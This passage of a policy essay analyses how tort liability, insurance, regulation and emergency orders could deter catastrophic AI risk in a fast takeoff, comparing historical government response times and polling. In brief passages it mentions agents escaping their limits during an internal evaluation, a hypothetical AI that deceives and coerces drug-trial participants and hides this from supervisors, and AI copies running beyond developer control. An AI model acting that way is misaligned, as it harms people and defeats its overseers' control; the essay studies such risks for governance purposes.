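Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative risk they discuss. In this scenario, an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent. They expect an unreliable system to fail at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, and they treat deception by AI as an engineering problem. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their readiness to set speculative risks aside and their belief that people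 can control AI without first aligning it with human intentions. The Hugging Face hack lends some support to each side. The agents escaped their limits during an internal evaluation, without any public adoption, but early enough to serve as a warning.

The table gives a rough classification of four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Needs wide adoption? | Needs slow physical work? | Can people undo it? |
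|---|---|---|---|
| Mass job losses | Yes | In some occupations | Mostly |
| Engineered pandemic | No | Yes, to make the pathogen | No |
| Major cyberattack | No | No | Usually |
| AI copies running beyond the developer's control | No | No | Perhaps not |

The objection is most convincing for job losses and least convincing for escaped AI copies. How much it should reassure governments depends on how much harm AI can do by digital means alone and how early the first irreversible step comes. Exercises in which AI agents attack the defences of power grids, banks and hospitals would help estimate the harm. The timing of the first irreversible step depends largely on what happens inside AI developers, including which permissions they give their systems and how often those systems exceed them.

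If a new law takes 51 weeks, the invented figure used here, whether it arrives in time depends on the date of that step. The law would be in time if the step came two years after the first recognisable sign, even if capability had risen enormously in between, but late if the step came after six months, even if most businesses took another 20 years to adopt the technology.

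## Liability theory: when the threat of a lawsuit deters and when it cannot

Tort law already covers AI developers, without new legislation. It lets people sue over injuries that don't involve a breach of contract, and it requires everyone to take reasonable care not to harm others. The threat of a lawsuit can deter a developer long before a court rules, so its effect in a fast takeoff depends on how much the developer expects to lose.

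### Liability compared with regulation

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, has done much of the work on this question. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, describes a firm that spends x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The total expected cost to society is

x + p(x) × h

Under strict liability, the firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Its expected cost, like society's, is then the cost of care plus the expected harm, so the level of care that is cheapest for the firm is also best for society. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it took less care than the court considers reasonable. If the court sets that standard correctly, the firm does best to meet it and owe nothing. Under both rules, the firm chooses its level of care when it plans the activity, so a ruling that comes ten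 years later can still deter it, as long as the firm expects the court to rule correctly and to add interest for the delay.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), a working paper that appeared in a journal in 1984, gives four factors for deciding when a society should rely on the threat of a lawsuit and when it should set safety rules instead. They are whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether firms might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

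For AI, the first factor mostly favours liability, because developers know their systems better than any agency does and liability leaves the choice of precautions to them. Running costs may favour it too, because courts and lawyers are needed only after someone suffers harm. But Shavell cites estimates that their work costs a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

The other two factors favour regulation. A developer may be unable to pay for a disaster, and may never face a suit over smaller harms. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was.

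Shavell concluded that liability works well for typical accidents, while activities with large hazards to health or the environment need direct rules. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, adds that using both is generally better, because regulators know too little to set exactly the right rules, and liability alone does not sufficiently deter firms that might escape suit or be unable to pay.

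### Harm larger than the firm

Suppose an AI project has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, so removing the risk is worth up to that much. But a developer worth $100 billion can lose no more than $100 billion. Its expected liability is 1% of that, or $1 billion, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to spend more than $1 billion on prevention. The remaining $99 billion of expected harm falls on other people.

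The judgment-proof problem arises when someone could cause more harm than they can pay for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) explains that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. Firms in this position take too little care, and they also take up activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm. A catastrophe could plausibly cause $10 trillion in harm. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

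Richer developers have more to lose. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic sought in November, the same risk would produce an expected liability of $14 billion, still only about a seventh of the expected harm. Even $14 billion is probably too high, because much of such a company's value is expected future profits, which a catastrophe could destroy before any victim collected.

A negligence rule makes the problem less severe. Suppose a precaution costs the $100 billion firm $800 million and halves the risk to 0.5%. Under strict liability, the precaution reduces the firm's expected payment by only $500 million, so it isn't worth the cost to the firm. Under a negligence rule, if courts regard the precaution as reasonable care, a firm that takes it owes nothing and avoids the whole $1 billion expected payment. Shavell proves a general version of this result. But a negligence rule helps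 only when courts can say what reasonable care is, and nobody yet knows how to make the most capable AI systems safe.

Shavell also reviews several remedies. A law could require firms to insure against the full harm, which works well if insurers can check how careful a firm is and set its premium accordingly. If they can't, compulsory insurance may make firms less careful. Shavell's example is an electric utility worth $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy for a nuclear plant. With its own money no longer at stake, the utility may skip safety inspections if the insurer wouldn't notice. A law could also limit the activity to firms with large assets, but that would shut out smaller firms whose work would be worth the risk. The threat of prison can deter people who have too little money to fear damages.

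### The chance that a court can still collect

A fast takeoff adds a second problem. Let c be the cost of a precaution and L the expected penalty that it would save the firm. Liability gives the firm a reason to take the precaution only if

c < q × L

where q is the chance that a court can still collect when the case ends. For an established firm in an ordinary industry, q may be close to 1 even if the case takes many years.

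A takeoff could lower q in several ways. People might lose control of AI systems, or the disaster might leave no working courts. The developer might become too powerful for a court to coerce, or a government might take it over and shield it from claims. A takeoff that went well could raise q, since the developer would be far richer and a working court could collect more from it.

A longer lawsuit leaves more time for one of these things to happen. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that a tort claim often takes "several years or even decades" to go from filing to final judgment. In US federal courts, civil cases that go to trial typically take two to three years to get there. A suit filed in December 2026 would probably not reach trial until late 2028 or 2029, after OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher.

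Suppose a case takes three years and the developer has a fixed chance, m, of passing beyond the courts' reach each month. Then q = (1 − m)^36. The table applies this formula to the firm worth $100 billion, using invented values of m.

| Monthly chance of losing the courts (m) | Chance of collecting (q) | Most the firm would spend to remove a 1% risk of $10 trillion in harm | Largest harm that higher damages could fully deter |
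|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| 1% | 70% | $700 million | $70 billion |
| 5% | 16% | $160 million | $16 billion |
| 10% | 2% | $20 million | $2 billion |

The last column concerns a standard remedy for cases where firms sometimes escape liability. Shavell notes that courts can restore the incentive by raising damages from h to h/q, which doubles the award if q is one half. But no court can collect more than the firm has, so the remedy works only while h/q is below the firm's assets. A low q therefore makes the judgment-proof problem worse, and if q is zero, no award is large enough.

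Even the table is too optimistic about the largest disasters, because such a disaster might end the court system. Liability would then fail no matter how slow the takeoff had been.

The firm acts on its own estimate of q, which may be wrong. Managers who think of AI as a normal technology will expect the firm to be in court in 2030 and will take care accordingly, while managers who expect a takeoff within two years will give the same lawsuit much less weight. Liability may therefore have the least influence on the people who most expect a takeoff, and some of them run the companies closest to causing one.

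Competition also raises c. Friedman points out that the first company to build a highly sophisticated general-purpose system may gain disproportionate market share, easier access to capital and geopolitical power. If being first is worth $1 trillion and a safety delay lowers a firm's chance of being first by one percentage point, the delay costs the firm $10 billion, which is ten times its expected liability in the example even with q at 100%.

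### Emergency orders

A court can order a defendant to stop an activity as well as to pay damages. Under the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side if the applicant shows that immediate and irreparable injury would otherwise follow. Judges sometimes do this on the day they receive the request. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it by the same period, or for longer if the other side agrees. A preliminary injunction requires notice to the other side and usually a hearing, but it can stay in force until the trial ends.

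In the earlier worked example, an agency needed two weeks to decide on a halt. A judge might need one day to order one, and the order wouldn't depend on whether the developer could pay damages. But first, someone outside the company has to learn what it is doing, show a personal and imminent injury, and persuade the judge that the claim will probably succeed. The opponents of the Large Hadron Collider failed to get an interim order even though the machine was public and its starting date was known. If a developer uses an AI system only internally, potential victims may not know that there is anything to stop.

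### Weil's proposal and its need for warning shots

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, accepts that courts can't collect damages after the worst disasters and proposes that they charge for the risk earlier. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) calls for strict liability, compulsory insurance and, for near-catastrophes, punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation for the victim's loss.

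Weil, a law professor, prefers strict liability because negligence covers too little. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with Filan, he compared AI developers to drivers. After a crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians. Similarly, a court applying negligence would be unlikely to ask whether a developer should have built a system at all.

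In the example given for the punitive damages proposal, a company uses an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant therefore receives another $20 million in punitive damages, so that the company pays the expected cost of a catastrophe that did not happen.

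Current US law is an obstacle to this change. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has indicated that awards more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. Weil told Filan that courts are unlikely to make the change themselves and that legislatures are more likely to.

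Firms may also be too optimistic about their own systems, so Weil would require insurance coverage that rises with a system's dangerous capabilities. To deploy a system, a developer would have to find an affordable policy or raise enough capital to insure itself. Weil says liability policies now cover only up to about $10 billion. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that insurers could price an unprecedented catastrophe, and note that insurers usually insist on a cap.

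Compulsory insurance could help with the timing problem because the developer would pay premiums before any harm occurred. But the premiums would still depend on q. An insurer that expects courts to be unable to enforce claims after a takeoff has no reason to charge for those claims, and competition between insurers would push the premium down. To avoid this, a government would have to set the premium itself or tax the expected harm, and either way it would need its own estimate of the risk.

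The scheme depends on warning shots. If the system in the drug trial had given no sign of trouble before a catastrophe, there would have been no lawsuit and no $2 billion award. If only one in ten deployments with this level of risk led to such a lawsuit, the award would have to be $20 billion for developers to face an expected liability of $2 billion. If only one in a hundred did, the award would have to be $200 billion, which the firm in the earlier example could not pay.

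Weil acknowledges this dependence but says that the scheme doesn't need many near-misses. Developers only have to expect that a dangerous system will probably cause one before it causes a catastrophe. In the ideal case, this expectation makes them so careful that no court ever awards the damages. The expectation is plausible if systems improve in small steps, but less so if a fast takeoff brings the large jumps between models that Ord warns about. Some near-misses would also happen entirely inside the developer's organization, leaving no injured outsider to sue.

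Developers might respond by preventing the near-misses and leaving the larger danger in place. For example, they could train a system not to deceive trial participants without changing whatever made it prone to deceive people. Weil thinks the scheme could fail this way, and would award the highest punitive damages where the precautions that prevent the small harm would also reduce the large one. A jury would need to understand the system's failure well to identify those cases.

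A developer might also avoid looking for problems. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that under a negligence rule, companies may investigate and document risks less, because the records could help a plaintiff. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but in Weil's scheme the size of the award depends on how dangerous the system looked when the company deployed it, so internal test results would still be valuable evidence for plaintiffs. A legislature could reduce the incentive to avoid testing by requiring the tests, which is a form of regulation.

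### Should liability or regulation come first?

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should have an "important, albeit subsidiary" role, filling the gap until proper regulation exists and supporting regulation afterwards. Besides the problems of causation and damages too large to pay, they point out that judges develop tort law one case at a time and that parties settle most viable claims before judgment, so precedents accumulate slowly. Liability's deterrent effect also depends on each firm's view of the danger. The companies that deploy most eagerly may be the ones that have most underestimated the risk, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to correct their mistake, whereas safety rules would bind them whatever they believed.

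Weil replies that legislation could settle the liability rules before the first case, because "the expectation of liability, not the actual damage awards" changes behaviour. Regulation also has a knowledge problem. Nobody can write rules that would make arbitrarily capable systems safe, short of a worldwide ban on building them, and regulators would have to estimate the risk earlier than a jury, with less evidence. A company that has to pay for all the risk it creates would have a reason to look for new safety methods, whereas a rule can usually require only known ones.

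This is a good argument for liability where harms are moderate and the courts will still be working, but it is weaker for a fast takeoff. The reply about slow courts works only if the courts can eventually collect, which is what q measures. Weil lists other limits, including foreign courts that ignore American judgments, governments that nationalise AI companies, and harm caused when one developer's progress pushes a rival to take more risks.

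The two sides' positions also overlap. Both want legislatures to act before a disaster, and Weil calls compulsory insurance a hybrid of liability and regulation. A legislature would have to enact these reforms early, as it would a safety rule, for them to affect decisions made during a takeoff.

### Sharing liability across the industry

Friedman proposes to make more money available by holding developers responsible for one another. If a company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay, the other leading AI companies would have to cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on its risk, judged by measures such as compute, model size and AI revenue. The idea comes from the associations through which American insurers pay the claims of an insurer that fails.

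The main attraction is that competitors would have a reason to watch one another. They understand the technology and can react faster than a regulator. They might share safety tools or agree on outside audits, and Friedman suggests exempting such cooperation from antitrust law. A company might take more risks if its rivals will help to pay, so in the simplest version the rivals pay only after the company has exhausted its own funds.

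Pooling helps less with the largest harms. Five companies worth $100 billion each could together pay $500 billion of a $10 trillion loss. Their combined expected liability for a 1% risk of that loss would be $5 billion, five times one company's but still a twentieth of the expected harm. Pooling would not raise q, because a court that could not collect from one developer after a takeoff might not be able to collect from the others. The monitoring could still be useful before a takeoff, but only if companies let rivals see internal work they now keep secret.

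### Suits and bills in late 2026

Courts have so far decided little about the liability of companies that develop general-purpose AI. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the case go ahead and treated the app as a product, and defective products are subject to stricter rules than ordinary negligence. The companies involved agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), an advocacy group, has also sued OpenAI.

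Weil notes that product liability requires a commercial sale, so it is little help against a system that a developer uses only for its own work. Ordinary negligence law can still apply. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a case in which a model creates a computer worm during internal testing, and the worm escapes and damages machines around the world. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable under existing law. The Hugging Face hack of 2026 also began with an internal evaluation and harmed an outsider.

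The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive but never adopted a separate AI Liability Directive (Tran 2026, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*). The revised directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

In mid-September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a Senate draft, one of several US proposals that appeared within a month. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, which is close to the combination of liability and regulation that Shavell's model favours. The draft would also override state AI laws. Tort law is mostly state law, and Weil has warned that judges may read a federal scheme as displacing tort suits unless the statute expressly preserves them.

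At the end of September, Senators Josh Hawley and Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that supporters argue the bill would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Criminal liability could deter even a company that could never pay the damages, but like civil liability, it requires a court that can still enforce its judgment.

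A week later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In Shavell's terms, the act would make developers less likely to escape suit. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

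Congress had passed none of these measures by early December. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and are preparing bills on testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which cites Reuters. The bills would still need President Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities in Congress to override a veto.

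## The historical record of how fast governments act after a shock

Bills like these often take Congress years, but after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue in 18 days. The historical record gives real times to compare with the invented ones in the worked example, where passing a new law took 51 weeks and using an existing power to order a halt took 18 weeks.

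| Measure | Legal basis | Start of the clock | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| All aircraft over the US ordered to land, 2001 | Existing power | First plane hits the World Trade Center | 55 minutes |
| All deposits at Silicon Valley Bank guaranteed, 2023 | Existing power | Bank fails | 2 days |
| Biblis nuclear plant in Germany closed, 2011 | Existing power (courts later disagreed) | Fukushima tsunami | 7 days |
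| US bank rescue, 2008 | New law | Lehman fails | 18 days |
| Patriot Act, 2001 | New law | 11 September attacks | 45 days |
| CARES Act, 2020 | New law | First US COVID-19 case announced | 66 days |
| German nuclear exit law, 2011 | New law | Fukushima tsunami | 142 days |
| US drug law reform, 1962 | New law | Thalidomide withdrawn in West Germany | 318 days |
| US workplace safety standards, 1981–2010 | New rules under an old law | Agency announces work on a standard | 93 months on average |
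| EU AI Act | New law | Commission's proposal, 2021 | 39 months to enter into force, 87 to apply in full |

### Powers that officials already had

The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17* notes that on 11 September 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already had a legal mandate to regulate the safety and security of civil aviation. The first hijacked plane hit the World Trade Center at 8:46. According to the Commission, a manager at the FAA's command centre asked headquarters whether to stop all departures nationwide, and the centre gave the order at 9:25 while executives were still discussing it. At 9:42, after news reports that a plane had struck the Pentagon, the centre's operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in the country to land, which nobody had ever done before. *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021) reports that about 4,500 aircraft landed safely and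 that the sky was clear of commercial and private flights by 12:16.

A government can hardly act faster than that, yet three of the four hijacked planes had already hit their targets when Sliney gave the order. The fourth crashed 21 minutes later, during a revolt by its passengers. The order could have stopped further hijackers from taking off, but not those already in the air. Air defence did worse, because the FAA didn't pass on what it knew in time. The military had nine minutes' notice of the first hijacked plane and none of the other three. Most of the delay that mattered came from detecting the hijackings and reporting them, and the legal power to ground aircraft couldn't have shortened it.

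The US government responded to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank within a weekend. The bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023. On Sunday, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) announced that depositors would have all their money on Monday, including amounts above the $250,000 that the FDIC normally insures (Treasury, Fed, and FDIC, 2023). They used a power that Congress had created in 1991 as an exception to the rule that the FDIC must deal with a failed bank as cheaply as possible. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026), two-thirds of each of the FDIC and Federal Reserve boards must recommend the exception in writing, and the Treasury secretary decides after consulting the president. Officials had also invoked it five times during the 2008–2009 crisis.

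The same regulators had been slow to act before the failure. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the San Francisco Fed had not recommended any enforcement action against the bank before it collapsed, despite serious problems with the bank's management and access to cash. At Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, a 2019 FDIC warning was still unresolved. The FDIC cut Signature's overall rating one day before the bank closed. The Federal Reserve (2023) admitted that its supervisors had not done enough about the weaknesses they found.

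GAO had warned of part of this in 2011. It told regulators that their triggers for early intervention relied on a bank's capital, which tends to fall only once the trouble is well advanced, and recommended adding triggers tied to unsafe practices. Regulators raised the capital thresholds but never added the other triggers. A government could make the same mistake with AI if it chose a trigger such as damage to the public, which may appear late.

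Acting fast also has drawbacks. The guarantee cost an estimated $16.7 billion, which the FDIC is recovering from other banks, and it may lead large depositors to worry less about risk. In a later audit, the GAO could not establish how the banking system would have fared without the guarantee.

After the Fukushima accident, German authorities acted faster than the law allowed. Three days after the tsunami of 11 March 2011 caused the accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a moratorium on a recent extension of reactors' operating lives, and the government soon decided to close seven older plants for three months. On 18 March, the state of Hesse ordered the two reactors at Biblis to close. An administrative court later ruled the order illegal, as World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful* reported, and the state lost its appeal. According to Power Magazine, the lower court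 found that the state ministry had exceeded its discretion and had not properly heard RWE, the plant's operator. The closure was so quick partly because RWE did not get a proper hearing.

The ruling came almost two years after the order, and the reactors never restarted. RWE had shut them down before it sued. A developer that thought it was weeks from a decisive lead might fight a shutdown order before obeying it, so a doubtful legal basis could be a bigger problem for a government in a takeoff than it was for Germany in 2011.

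### Laws passed in a crisis

President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The act expanded the government's surveillance powers. The Justice Department had wanted some of those powers for years, so it was able to send Congress a draft within about ten days. Congress set several of the powers to expire at the end of 2005, which made the bill easier to vote for.

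The bank rescue of 2008 also drew on an earlier draft, which Treasury staff had outlined in April, five months before Lehman failed. The House of Representatives still rejected the bill on 29 September. Share prices plunged that day, and a revised version became law on 3 October. The Treasury had asked for the money to buy bad mortgage assets, but the law's wording was broad enough to let it buy shares in the banks instead, a change it announced less than two weeks later.

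Germany's exit law took longer, but legislators had a 2002 phase-out law to build on. They had loosened it only in December 2010, when they extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years, according to the Federal Constitutional Court. The law of 31 July 2011 reversed the extension and set fixed closing dates. It permanently closed eight of the country's 17 reactors, the seven shut under the moratorium and one already out of service.

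Years of litigation followed. In *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that most of the law was valid but part of it violated the owners' property rights. Legislators tried to fix this in 2018, but the court found in 2020 that they had failed. None of this kept the reactors open, so the mistakes cost money but did not reduce safety.

### Rules that take years

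The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets workplace safety rules in the United States. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) examined the 58 significant standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010. They took 93 months on average, ranging from 15 months to about 19 years. GAO's interviewees blamed growing procedural requirements, shifting priorities and the strict tests that courts apply to OSHA's evidence. Congress or a court set a timetable for nine of the standards, and those took 55 months on average.

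OSHA can also issue emergency rules without going through most of this procedure. As of 2012, it had not done so since 1983 because it found the required evidence so hard to assemble. In November 2021, it issued an emergency rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested regularly. The Supreme Court blocked the rule ten weeks later. An emergency power may therefore be of little use if officials can't prove the danger to the required standard in time.

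The European Union's AI Act is on a similar timetable. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before most people had heard of large language models, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. During the negotiations, Parliament and the member states' governments added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Those rules have applied since August 2025, but the companies that provide the models could not be fined until August 2026.

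The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring and in medical devices, were due to apply in August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type of system. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards were late and some national authorities were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that the first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026. If the new dates hold, the act will apply in full 87 months after it was proposed, close to OSHA's average.

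The EU took eight months even to postpone the rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) is dated 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines. Raposo (2026) complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only gained time, and that the real fault remains because the act still demands too much of high-risk systems.

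The same regulation shows that the EU can move faster on a specific and visible harm. It bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, just over four months after the regulation was published.

### Thalidomide

Thalidomide is the best-known case in which a rule already in place worked while governments elsewhere reacted too late. The West German company Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative in October 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It harmed more than 10,000 babies, many of them born with shortened or missing limbs.

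The American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. Under a 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier, thought Merrell's evidence was poor and declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Merrell resubmitted several times and complained to Kelsey's superiors. In February 1961, Kelsey read a letter in a British medical journal that linked thalidomide to nerve damage, and asked Merrell to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

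Nobody at the FDA knew about the birth defects yet. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, warned Grünenthal about them in November 1961, and the company withdrew thalidomide in West Germany within two weeks, four years after launching it. Merrell gave up its American application in March 1962.

The company had to supply evidence of safety, and Kelsey could refuse approval until it did. She did not have to detect the harm, prove what caused it or wait for a new law. This kind of licensing rule can work however fast the danger develops, as long as the developer needs permission and the agency can judge the evidence. The outcome still depended on Kelsey, because a less stubborn official could have let the 60 days run out.

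The licence covered sale but not testing, and Merrell had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors for what it called trials. At least 17 American babies were born with defects linked to the drug. A licence for AI systems that applied only at public release would leave a similar gap for internal deployment.

The wider reform moved much more slowly. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the drug industry since 1959 and introduced a bill in April 1961, but by the summer of 1962 opponents had stripped out much of it. On 15 July 1962, the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story. President Kennedy signed a strengthened version of the bill 87 days later, on 10 October. The law ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Britain did not license drugs by law until 1968, and West Germany did not until 1976.

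The licence Kelsey used also came from a reaction to a disaster. In 1937, a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and Congress passed the 1938 law within a year, using a bill that had been before it since 1933. A law passed after one disaster can therefore protect against a larger one later, but only if the first is small enough to survive and there is enough time between them. Strict licensing can also cause deaths by delaying useful drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had sharply reduced the number of new medicines without making them noticeably better.

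### Where the speed came from

The fastest governments used powers they already had. When they needed a new law, they usually had a draft or an earlier law to work from, and the harm was obvious. Most of the fast measures were also simple to state, such as landing the planes, guaranteeing the deposits or closing the plants. OSHA's standards and the AI Act govern how thousands of firms operate, so they take longer to write and comply with.

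Visible harm saves time at several stages of a government's response. In the worked example, detection, disclosure and attribution take 13 weeks before legislators begin to decide. If Congress then decided as quickly as it did on the Patriot Act, in about six and a half weeks, and enforcement still took eight weeks, the new law would arrive after 27 weeks, just past the point of no return at 26. If everyone had seen the harm and its cause on the first day, the law would arrive after about 14 weeks. When a takeoff starts inside a company, governments face the longer timeline unless developers have to report what they see.

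Harm alone is not enough to make a government act quickly. In 2006, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, recommended a federal rule on explosive dust in factories. According to testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, a sugar dust explosion killed 14 workers at a Georgia refinery in 2008, iron dust killed five more in Gallatin in 2011, and OSHA still had no rule nearly six years after the recommendation.

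This case matters because the fast responses are a biased sample. People remember the Patriot Act and the bank rescue because Congress acted, and nobody keeps a full list of the shocks after which it did nothing. The table shows how fast governments can move when conditions favour it, not how often they do, and the average response across all shocks would certainly be slower.

Counting from the event that makes legislators act also makes governments look faster, because the first recognisable sign usually comes long before it. The 2008 rescue took 18 days from Lehman's collapse, but nearly 14 months from August 2007, when credit markets started to seize up. The reform of drug law took 87 days from the newspaper story, 318 days from thalidomide's withdrawal in Germany and five years from the day the drug went on sale there.

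### COVID-19 and exponential growth

The American response to COVID-19 was quick by the usual standards of government but slow compared with the spread of the virus. The president declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020, when the country had roughly 2,000 confirmed cases. The CARES Act, which provided about $2 trillion in economic relief, became law on 27 March, when there were about 100,000. Confirmed cases had grown fiftyfold in 14 days, doubling every two and a half days, though wider testing explains part of the rise. The act paid people and firms for the damage rather than stopping the spread, which may be why Congress agreed on it so easily.

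An existing power even slowed one part of the response. In early February, the health secretary declared an emergency that let the FDA authorise tests quickly, but it also meant that hospital laboratories needed authorisation for their own tests. The official test kits turned out to be faulty, and the FDA did not relax the requirement until 29 February.

Britain announced its lockdown on 23 March. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that June that infections had been doubling every three or four days before the lockdown, and that imposing it a week earlier would have cut the death toll by at least half. At that rate, a week's delay roughly quadruples the number of infections when the measure begins.

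The comparison with AI is imperfect because software improves far more slowly than the virus spread, at least at first. In the growth model used earlier, the first doubling after full automation takes 4.5 months, but by the time the pace has risen tenfold, a doubling takes two weeks. In 45 days, the time the Patriot Act took to become law, software would improve by about 23% starting from full automation, and almost 50-fold starting from the tenfold pace.

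## Polling evidence on how fast public opinion and mobilization respond

Legislators act faster when voters are alarmed, so the response lag depends partly on how quickly voters become alarmed and how long their alarm lasts. Pollsters have measured both after nuclear accidents since 1979, and they were asking about AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

A change in what people say they think (their attitudes) is only the first step. They also have to care about the issue more than about others (salience) and then act on it, such as by marching, giving money or voting (mobilization). Policy usually changes even later. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) shows that attitudes and salience can differ widely. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in late May and early June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct,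 but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked at least two other issues above AI.

### Attention cycles and focusing events

In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem tends to rise and fall. In this "issue-attention cycle", experts know about a problem long before most people do. A dramatic event then alarms the public, who at first feel confident that society can solve the problem. Later they notice how much a solution would cost and how many people benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. They get discouraged or bored, and their attention moves to another issue. Downs thought that agencies and programmes set up during the enthusiastic stage usually outlast the public's interest. A short period of alarm could therefore leave behind an institution that still has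 its powers years later.

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden and fairly rare, and either do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Such an event opens the political agenda for a while, but advocates have to be ready to use the opening. Scientists and engineers, for example, used earthquakes to argue for safer buildings, but few organised advocates used hurricanes in this way.

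Even when a focusing event leads to a law, the law can take a long time to pass. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on an oil spill law when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. It then passed one, which President George H. W. Bush signed 17 months after the spill.

### Polls after nuclear accidents

CBS News, at first together with the *New York Times*, has asked Americans since 1977 whether they approve of building more nuclear power plants.

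| Date of poll | Approve | Most recent major accident |
|---|---|---|
| July 1977 | 69% | None |
| April 1979 | 46% | Three Mile Island, days earlier |
| 1986 | 34% | Chernobyl, the same year |
| 1991 | 41% | Chernobyl, five years earlier |
| July 2008 | 57% | Chernobyl, 22 years earlier |
| March 2011 | 43% | Fukushima, days earlier |

The accidents probably did not cause all of these falls, because the previous polls were taken 21 months before Three Mile Island and nearly three years before Fukushima. Gallup asks Americans every March whether they favour nuclear energy, and its 2011 poll, which finished a few days before the tsunami, found 57% support. Four days after the tsunami, 70% of Americans told Gallup they had become more worried about a nuclear disaster in their own country. In March 2012, support was again 57%. It dropped to 44% in 2016 without a new accident, and Gallup suggested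 that cheap fuel was the reason.

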